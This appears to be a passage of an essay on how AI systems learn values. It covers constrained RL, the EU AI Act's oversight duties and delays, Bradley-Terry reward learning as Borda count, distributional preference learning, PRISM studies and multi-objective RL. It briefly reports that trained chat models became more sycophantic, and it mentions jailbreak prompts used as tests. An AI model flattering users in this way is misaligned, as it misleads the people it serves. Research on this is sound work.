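$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

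$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen under the policy. So the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its average total cost at or below $d$.

A common way to do this is to train the agent on $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below it. The LowSalt4Life 2 researchers suggested a fixed penalty per message for later trials, which would mean choosing the penalty first and finding out afterwards how many interruptions result. A constraint instead lets the designer set the acceptable number of interruptions, and training adjusts the penalty to meet that limit.

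The medicine reminder shows what such a limit can and can't do. Suppose the reward is the health score, which is 1.0 for naming the medicine on the screen (A), 0.6 for the neutral prompt (B) and 0.0 for sending nothing (C). The cost is the loss of privacy, which is 1.0 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.0 for C. The system chooses once a day, and every day counts equally. If the average daily cost may not exceed 0.3, the best policy is to send B every day.

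With the limit raised to 0.5, the best policy shows A on two days in seven and B on the other five, for an average cost of $(2 \times 1.0 + 5 \times 0.3)/7 = 0.5$. Health rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. The policy meets the limit exactly, but twice a week it shows the name of the patient's medicine where her colleagues may read it.

An average limit of this kind falls far short of a right. The designer could forbid A altogether, but then the patient couldn't have it even in an empty room, where it would expose nothing. Gabriel calls constrained methods perhaps the most promising approach to rights, but cautions that designers must specify the constraints fully in advance and that the trained agent tends to respect them only approximately. Few researchers in machine ethics have tried these methods. Vishwanath and colleagues list three works that use constrained or safe reinforcement learning,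 compared with 13 that give the agent several objectives.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires some of these precautions for high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it does certain jobs in fields such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, or serves as a safety component of certain products, such as medical devices. The European Commission lists seven duties for suppliers of such systems: they must assess and reduce risks, use good data, log what the system does, document it for the authorities, inform the organisations that deploy it, provide for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure.

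The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the rule on oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to override the system or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. None of this requires the system to have moral values of its own.

Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that should check compliance. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. However, suppliers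 and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a policy updates itself every week, those updates may or may not count as a significant design change.

Some rules were not delayed. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). However, the European Commission explains that the Act does not cover research and development before release, so an experimental internal model like the one in the Medicare breach might fall outside the high-risk duties.

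Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks by contrast that the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given Brussels more time. Whichever side is right about the burden, the postponement matters for the argument that engineering and law are enough, because a central part of the legal protection in Europe will not apply before the end of 2027.

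### Who chooses the limit

Critics of the engineering view reply that good engineering already depends on moral values. Somebody has to decide which harms to measure and how much of each to allow, and these are moral decisions.

In the reminder example, training with a limit of 0.5 settles on a penalty of about 0.57, the value at which A and B score equally. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy sends B one day in three and nothing on the other days, and the penalty rises to 2. An engineer who tightens the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 has therefore made privacy count 3.5 times as much relative to health. The choice of what to limit matters just as much, because a designer who limits only the number of messages does not limit embarrassment at all.

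The same is true of the law. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which are close to a cost and a limit in the formula. It also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. In practice, the first judge is the supplier, who runs the tests and wants to sell the system.

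*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, called the European Commission's version of this test unworkable. It recommended that the test consider what is reasonable, weigh costs against benefits and give the people affected more say. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* discusses the presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a company following the technical standards complies with the law. The committees that write these standards therefore decide some moral questions, and the standards are late.

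So the reply refutes the view that a constraint makes a system morally neutral, but it doesn't show that the machine has to learn values. Doctors made a moral judgement about pain and the risk of death when they set the number of minutes during which the morphine pump's button does nothing, and the pump only has to apply that number. Because people wrote the number down, others can read it, object to it and change it, which is much harder with a reward spread across the weights of a neural network.

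Giving the machine a moral theory wouldn't remove the human choice either. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in simple simulated dilemmas to act under uncertainty between moral theories, weighting each theory by how much belief it deserves. Those degrees of belief come from outside the agent, for example from its designer or a survey of the people concerned. Gabriel's question about who chooses the values applies to the survey as much as to the pump.

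A written limit works less well when the right limit varies between people and situations. A doctor can set the pump for each patient, but an app with a million users has nobody to do that, and the right limit for one woman may differ between her kitchen and the bus. A short list of settings would be enough if a few differences accounted for most of the disagreement. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that agents able to follow moral norms could work safely in many more places. This seems the best case for learning, because it could extend the use of these systems to situations for which nobody can write adequate limits in advance. How many such situations there are depends on how much people's judgements differ, and on whether a designer could predict the differences from things a system can observe.

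## One reward learned from everybody

Developers usually learn a reward by collecting choices from many people, leaving out who made each one, and fitting a single reward to all the choices. This method doesn't account for how much people's judgements differ, and the trained system works towards the same reward whoever is using it.

### The case for a shared reward

A shared reward requires very little data from each person. Thousands of patients can contribute one comparison each, and a patient who has made none still gets a working app on her first day. A separate reward for each patient would require many comparisons from every one of them, and health apps like LowSalt4Life 2 collect little data per person. Pooling also helps because people misread answers and get tired. In a large pool their errors mostly offset each other, whereas a reward fitted to one person's thirty comparisons would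 fit the errors too.

A single reward also treats everybody the same. Two students who ask the same question about abortion don't get different answers based on the system's guesses about their religion, and the developer doesn't have to keep a record of anyone's values. An auditor can't read a reward off the weights of a neural network, but she can score a fixed list of cases, and the result holds for every user. If a million users each had their own reward, she could check only a sample of those rewards.

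Finally, the method made chatbots usable. Early large language models tended to continue a text rather than answer the person who wrote it. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on pooled human feedback to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year. People agree on much of what makes one answer better than another, such as following the instructions and not inventing facts, and a single reward is enough to teach those qualities.

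### What Bradley-Terry learning does with disagreement

When people disagree, one score per option has to represent many opinions, and it isn't obvious which score training will produce. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked this out in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing, what day it is or what instructions the raters had.

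They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

In the earlier medicine reminder example, option A names the medicine on the screen, B shows a neutral prompt and C sends nothing. Suppose 60% of patients rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

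| Option | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

B wins, although 60% of patients prefer A to B.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. If the model predicts fewer wins for B than B really had, raising B's score makes the recorded choices more probable, so training raises it. It stops when each option's predicted wins, averaged over its opponents, match its real ones. In the notation of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), slightly simplified, the fitted scores satisfy

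$$\text{Borda}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

The sum runs over all $m$ options, including $x$ itself, which counts as a tie. Counting the tie moves every Borda count towards 0.5 but doesn't change the order of the options. The right-hand side depends on the option only through $r(x)$ and rises with it, so an option with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

For the reminders, the best fit gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24. The model predicts that 58% of patients would pick B over A, but 60% actually pick A. It predicts that 78% would pick A over C and 82% would pick B over C, but the true figures are 60% and 100%. All three predictions are wrong, even though the share of patients who pick each option, averaged over its two pairs, is exactly right.

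B's win also depends on C, which rarely wins a comparison. If the developers never ask about C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Even with C included, A wins if they ask people to compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Whoever chooses the comparisons can therefore change the winner even if nobody's preferences change.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it only makes the reward implicit and includes no theory of whose preferences count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers end up with Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. Developers could choose another rule, since *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training objectives that correspond to other classical voting rules.

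*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that seems to contradict the theorem. It shows that the standard method chooses an option that beats every other head to head, provided a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many datasets have just one label per pair. But an option that beats all others in such data has won every comparison it was in, so its Borda count is perfect too. Suppose a different patient, picked at random, answers each of the three questions about reminders. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and otherwise each option wins one. The proof holds for the recorded labels, which may not match what the majority of patients prefer.

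### A fault or a fair compromise

B is a reasonable choice for the reminder because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of patients would rather have no reminder than one that names their medicine. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and people often want broad acceptability from a compromise.

But the method chooses B without measuring how strongly anyone prefers A or B. Using the health and privacy scores from the earlier table, suppose the majority puts 70% of its weight on health and the minority puts 40%. On average, A is worth 0.58 to a patient and B is worth 0.64. If the weights on health are 90% and 45% instead, A is worth 0.72 and B only 0.63. Each patient's ranking is the same in both cases, so the choices and the learned reward are the same too. But B is better on average in the first case, and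 A is better in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from choices of this kind, however many choices it has.

In their own example, where the stakes are higher, a company trains a chatbot to help students with college applications. It asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording college. With only two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule, and there is no middle option that could protect the poorer students.

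Giving more weight to strong feelings risks catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Someone outraged by any mention of contraception would outweigh ten people who would find it mildly useful.

Pooling works better when the disagreement is closer to noise. If people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the learned reward ranks the options by average value under mild conditions. This assumption is plausible for slips of attention but much less so for the reminders, because patients disagree more about A than about B.

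Raters can also gain by lying under Borda count. Suppose the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer no reminder to a neutral one. B's Borda count falls to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. Paid raters have little reason to lie, but users who know that their clicks train a chatbot may have a reason to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed learning method, the Median-of-MLEs, that is approximately strategyproof, meaning raters can gain little by lying.

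B seems a defensible decision about reminders, but Bradley-Terry learning is a poor way to reach it. The procedure would still have chosen B if the majority had cared enormously about seeing the name, and it would have chosen A if nobody had included C.

### How much average welfare pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how far a method trained on pooled choices can fall short of what would be best for people on average. In their model, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number $\beta$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. At $\beta=4$, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 98% of the time.

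They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, people could have had twice as much. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.07 at $\beta=4$, even with unlimited data.

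A numerical version of their argument shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 9.4% of people value one particular answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. At $\beta=4$, the first group chooses the particular answer almost every time, and the rest choose against it only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The particular answer is worth 0.094 on average and each of the others about 0.045, but the choices don't distinguish it from the rest.

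The standard method can do worse than this limit. When nothing restricts how far the trained model can move from its reference copy, the distortion of Borda count is at most the square of the expression above, or about 4.3 at $\beta=4$. But developers normally penalise moving away from the reference copy, and with that penalty the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$.

This happens when most of the comparisons involve an answer that the finished model will hardly ever give. Suppose 94% of people value answer X at 0.25, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 6% value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. Nearly all comparisons are between Z and one of the other two. At $\beta=4$, Y beats Z 7.6% of the time and X beats Z 7.5% of the time, so Y gets a slightly higher score than X. Z scores highest, and the order of X and Y wouldn't matter if the model could give Z. If the reference copy almost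 never produces Z, though, the penalty keeps the trained model from giving it, and training favours Y over X, even though Y is worth 0.06 on average and X about 0.24.

Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee for the average. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in people's comparisons. For the reminders, however, it would choose A for everybody, because A beats both alternatives by 60 to 40. This guarantee therefore doesn't necessarily help the minority.

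Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as true values, simulated one choice per person and trained on the choices alone. For each of six overlapping groups, such as parents or people who work from home, they then compared what the group got with its best fixed mixture of coffees.

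Nash learning on the whole population had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-off group, so a mixture chosen for that group would have been worth roughly 28% more to it. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Learning from the whole population raised average welfare above the random level but lowered it for several groups. A version that used group membership reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theory offers no guarantee in that case, so the loss was mild compared with what the theory allows. The experiment didn't include the standard Bradley-Terry method, and the choice of a coffee matters less than advice about a grant.

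### Predicting a spread of scores

The choices may still show where people disagree, even if they can't show how much people value each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which still learns from the pooled data but predicts a spread of scores for each option instead of one number.

In one version, the model gives option $x$ a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, as for a bell curve. The probability that a person picks $x$ over $y$ is then

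$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. With standard deviations of 2 it is 0.64. Training looks for the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. Another version, called categorical, divides the probability among a fixed row of possible scores. In both, the spread stands for hidden context, so it doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate.

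Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was equal to its number. From 0.8 upwards, a coin flip that the model couldn't see made an option worth either twice its number or nothing, so its average value was still its number. Ordinary learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option at 1.0, the best on average, no higher than one at 0.45. Distributional learning correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8.

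They then used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which of the two criteria the rater used. The researchers tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

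| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores did not help by itself. The categorical model's average score favoured the harmful answer more often than ordinary learning did. The improvement came from the cautious score, taken near the bottom of the predicted spread, at the first percentile. An answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a low cautious score. With the bell-curve version, the cautious score reduced the failure rate to 20.3%.

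The researchers also used the spreads to calculate how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. In the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. A developer could use such a drop to detect that a dataset mixes standards, even if nobody recorded them.

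The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values. The formula also treats the scores of two options as independent, even though the same person judges both. A wide spread in the scores for A doesn't show which patients dislike it.

Choosing the cautious score is a moral decision. In the case where A is worth 0.72 on average and B 0.63, a cautious system would send B even if the model's estimates of the patients' values were exact, because B's lowest score is 0.61 and A's is 0.45. That protects whoever fares worst, but people who want the greatest total benefit would prefer A.

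### How much people disagree

The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, was an early attempt to measure moral disagreement on a large scale. Visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare when it couldn't save everyone, and the experiment collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. People broadly favoured saving more lives, and saving the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between groups of countries. The visitors were volunteers, and the dilemmas were much starker than most of what people ask a chatbot.

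*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Some conversations were about the participants' values or about topics on which people in their community disagree. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike a choice between two answers, the slider gives some idea of how strongly a person feels, although two people who like an answer equally may score it differently, say 80 and 60.

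Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89. They disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their values, where the average rating was 54 with a standard deviation of 26. The agreement on the first three qualities fits the case for a shared reward fairly well, because it suggests that people want much the same thing from factual answers. However, the sample contained only English speakers and was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

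Existing data may also make people look more alike than they are. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four answers from language models, three of which the researchers had hand-picked to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Many people fell near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly one way or the other.

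The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested were far more uniform. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and by the researchers' measure they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model answered the same request four times, on average only 15% of the sets of four included an answer that reflected traditional values.

Developers usually ask people to compare answers that a model has produced. Suppose someone who is grieving would like an answer that draws on her faith, but all four candidates are secular. She picks the one she finds kindest, and the data record a preference for a secular answer. A reward learned from these comparisons can't recover her wish for that kind of answer, whether it is learned from everyone's choices or only from hers.

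Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for four answers at once that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. In training experiments with such sets, models learned to favour chosen values much more successfully. For the fine-tuning methods, win rates against the original model rose from close to 50% to around 70–90%. Another language model made the choices and judged the results, so these experiments show what a model can learn from the data, but not whether people would be happier with it.

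Community Alignment, a dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly see disagreement about the same question. The Anthropic dataset, by contrast, had 115 raters and one rater per prompt, so a reward fitted to it in effect pools the views of those 115 people.

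### Pooled and individual training with real users

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared reward leaves people worse off, which disagreement on a survey doesn't prove. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, came back and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a small language model in its original form. The second was that model trained on everybody's PRISM ratings together. The third was trained the same way but also learned a short code for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth was a model with a written description of the user in its instructions.

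After one reply, participants chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the written description 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the individual one 5.8 points above it. Pooling therefore produced about three quarters of the gain from individual training. This may be partly because different people ask different questions, so a model can adapt somewhat to its users by learning what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

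This is the best evidence here in favour of a shared reward, but the gain is partly superficial. Both trained models wrote longer answers, which people tend to prefer. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much more of its lead than the individual one. Both models also became more sycophantic, and participants gave sycophantic answers higher ratings. ChatGPT also became more sycophantic after OpenAI added users' clicks to its reward.

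The small difference between pooled and individual training also doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing. According to Zhang and colleagues, half of the PRISM participants made at most 19 comparisons, and the answers they compared varied little in the values they expressed. The individual model therefore had little data for learning how people differ. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per person and more varied answers, so repeating the experiment with its participants would be a much fairer test of what a shared reward leaves out.

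## Several values, weighted differently for different people

Learning a separate reward for each person takes more comparisons than most people will ever make. Developers could instead learn once, for everybody, how well each option serves health, privacy and other values. They would then need to learn only how much weight each person or group gives each value.

In the medicine reminder example, suppose again that 60% of patients put 90% of their weight on health and the other 40% put 45% on it. Naming the medicine is the best single choice for everybody, with an average value of 0.72 per patient. If each group gets the option that suits its weights, the average rises to 0.80.

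### Vector rewards and the Pareto frontier

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each goal after each action, instead of a single number. Each policy therefore earns a separate total for each goal, such as health or privacy. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. All three reminder options are on the frontier. A ringtone that reads out the name of the medicine, with 0.9 for health and 0.0 for privacy, would not be, because option A is better for health and no worse for privacy.

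To choose from the frontier, developers usually add up the totals with weights. If a patient gives health a weight of $w$ and privacy a weight of $1-w$, naming the medicine (A), the neutral prompt (B) and sending nothing (C) are worth

$$A = w, \qquad B = 0.7 - 0.1w, \qquad C = 1 - w.$$

Option C is best for her if $w$ is below about 0.33, A is best if $w$ is above about 0.64, and B is best in between.

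A developer who fixes the weights before training gets one of these policies and never sees the others. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) warns that merging goals into one reward may limit how much of the frontier training explores. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, add that merging them makes the trade-offs harder to see and change. With separate rewards, a developer can train a range of policies and choose among them afterwards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, argues that separate rewards may also help produce aligned behaviour that would be difficult or impossible to produce with a single reward.

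However, a weighted sum can't reach every policy on the frontier. A fourth option, D, is a small badge without text that scores 0.3 for health and 0.8 for privacy. None of the other three options beats it on one value without losing on the other. But sending B on half the days and C on the other half averages 0.3 for health and 0.85 for privacy, so no weights would make D the best choice. That is fine for a patient who cares about averages, but one who wants a privacy score of at least 0.8 every day would choose D, and no pair of weights can express that preference.

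### A weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

Absolute prohibitions raise the same difficulty. If breaking a confidence has a finite weight, it seems that a large enough gain in health could always justify it. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows that a finite weight can be enough to uphold a prohibition in a small, fully known world.

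In this approach, a moral value is a set of norms plus a score from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy each action is. The agent has an ordinary reward for its own task and a separate ethical reward. It loses 1 in ethical reward whenever it breaks a norm and gains the score of any praiseworthy action. A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible.

One example is a simulation called the Public Civility Game. Two agents are on their way to work, and one finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and -1 for every other step. It also receives an ethical reward of -1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin.

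The method first finds every policy that is best for some weight on the ethical reward. Here there are three, with the following discounted totals:

| Policy | Own task | Ethical reward | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm against hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
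| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

It then takes the policy with the most ethical reward and the runner-up and finds the weight at which they tie:

$$0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, \quad\text{so}\quad w = 7.$$

With a weight of 7.1, the simulated agent learned to use the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever the world has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy is possible. The best ethical policy earns more ethical reward than each other policy on the frontier, by a fixed amount in each case. Since there are finitely many of these other policies, a large enough weight on ethical reward makes this difference exceed anything they gain elsewhere.

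This is a good answer to the objection about prohibitions as long as the designer knows the stakes. If everything in the agent's own task counted ten times as much, the tie would come at a weight of 70, and an agent with a weight of 7.1 would go back to throwing rubbish at its neighbour. A patient who thinks that nothing justifies breaking a confidence is ruling out every reason, including those the designer didn't list.

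Harland and colleagues mention two alternatives to a weighted sum. One ranks policies by the most important value and uses the others only to break ties. With privacy first, the reminder system would always send nothing, since even a tiny gain in privacy would outrank any gain in health. The other sets a threshold, such as a privacy score of at least 0.7, and picks the policy that is best for health among those that meet it, which gives the neutral prompt. The threshold seems closer to what most people mean by a right, though someone still has to choose where to set it.

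The guarantee also excludes moral dilemmas, in which every available action breaks some norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell in arguing that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This argument seems inadequate for a system with a million users, because the system would resolve the dilemma the same way every time.

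The 2022 method handles a single value and puts it first for everybody. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several values in order of priority. In the paper's demonstration, a simulated car behaves differently depending on the order of three values: safety, achievement (reaching the destination) and comfort. So two people could each have a guarantee for their own order of values.

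### Learning rewards from experts and weights from questions

In these examples the researchers wrote the rewards themselves. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) instead learns most of the rewards from demonstrations and the weights from answers to questions.

In the first step, several experts demonstrate how to behave, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from each expert's behavior. The method then divides each reward by the total that an imitation of that expert earns, so that no reward dominates because its numbers are large. The researchers can also add a hand-written reward for the main task.

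The second step finds the weights. At first the method treats all combinations of weights as equally plausible and trains the agent on their average. A person then compares two of the agent's runs and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the runs' weighted totals, uses this choice to update how plausible each combination is. Training continues with the new average, and the person compares another pair. The method selects pairs to narrow down the weights a lot whichever run the person prefers.

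The method may need only a few answers, because it has only a handful of weights to learn. A patient who picks the neutral prompt over the named medicine probably gives health less than 64% of the total weight. If she also picks the neutral prompt over no reminder, she probably gives health more than 33%. Those two answers are enough to choose her reminder.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, Emergency, the agent has 75 time steps in a burning room with six lost people. The hand-written reward is 0.1 for each step the agent spends at the fire extinguisher and zero for helping anyone. A program supplied 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and answered 25 questions about which run was better. It always chose the run that saved more people and used firefighting only to break ties.

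The agent trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps fighting the fire. The researchers also trained an agent with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from choices. After 1,000 comparisons, that agent saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. The researchers gave it more comparisons than MORAL to make up for its lack of demonstrations and a hand-written reward. Even so, MORAL started with a correct reward for firefighting, where the other method did badly.

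The second world, Delivery, has 12 places to deliver packages, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. One set of demonstrations concentrated on helping and the other on cleaning, and both avoided the vases. A program then answered 25 questions according to a target ratio, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. Across all the ratios tested, most of the trained agents came close to the target. They broke more vases when deliveries had more weight, because the hand-written delivery reward didn't include vases.

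In a further test, the researchers left out the delivery reward and had the program always prefer the run that broke *more* vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both learned rewards penalised broken vases and no combination of positive weights could favour breaking them. This is an advantage over learning one reward from choices, because the person who sets the weights can settle disputes between the experts but can't overturn what they agree on. This protection works only if every reward in the mixture is safe, which the delivery reward was not.

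A program answered all of these questions in place of a person. When it gave random answers to 10% of 50 questions, the agents strayed much further from their targets, and people may well be less consistent than that. Peschl and colleagues also let a single person set the weights. Each run produces one policy for one set of weights, so another patient with different weights would need another run. The weights are also harder to interpret than those in the reminder example, because they apply to experts instead of values. For example, if a nurse protects both health and privacy in her demonstrations, she contributes one reward that mixes the two.

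### Groups with similar weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn one reward per value and one set of weights per group of people. They again assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it.

In their method, each person answers two kinds of question about pairs of behaviours: which one serves a given value better, and which one the person prefers overall. The answers to the first kind train one neural network per value, shared by everyone. The method uses the answers to the second kind to form groups. It puts each person in the group whose value weights best predict her choices, adjusts the weights to fit the members, and repeats. Solutions score higher when their groups differ clearly, so the method doesn't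 simply give each person a group of her own.

The method also trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so one network can serve every group. It collects people's feedback on behaviour the agent has tried throughout training, because a reward that fits an initial set of comparisons may be wrong for behaviour that appears only later.

The researchers tested their new method on simulated people. In the Firefighters world, 15 people shared five sets of weights on professionalism, which means following best practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. In the Multivalued Car world, 28 people shared 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. The researchers compared the new method with their earlier one, which makes no further queries during training, and with an existing method that learns separate rewards but doesn't form groups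 while it learns.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted people's overall choices in new comparisons. It also shows the largest loss, meaning how far the groups' policies fall short for the weights they serve worst.

| Method | Firefighters: choices predicted | Firefighters: largest loss | Car: choices predicted | Car: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, no further questions | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
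| Existing method, no groups while learning | 92.2% | 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.2 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

The most useful result, in the first row, is that the earlier method predicted choices in the Firefighters world almost as well as the existing one but produced useless policies. A developer who checks a learned reward only against people's recorded choices could therefore approve one that leads to terrible behaviour.

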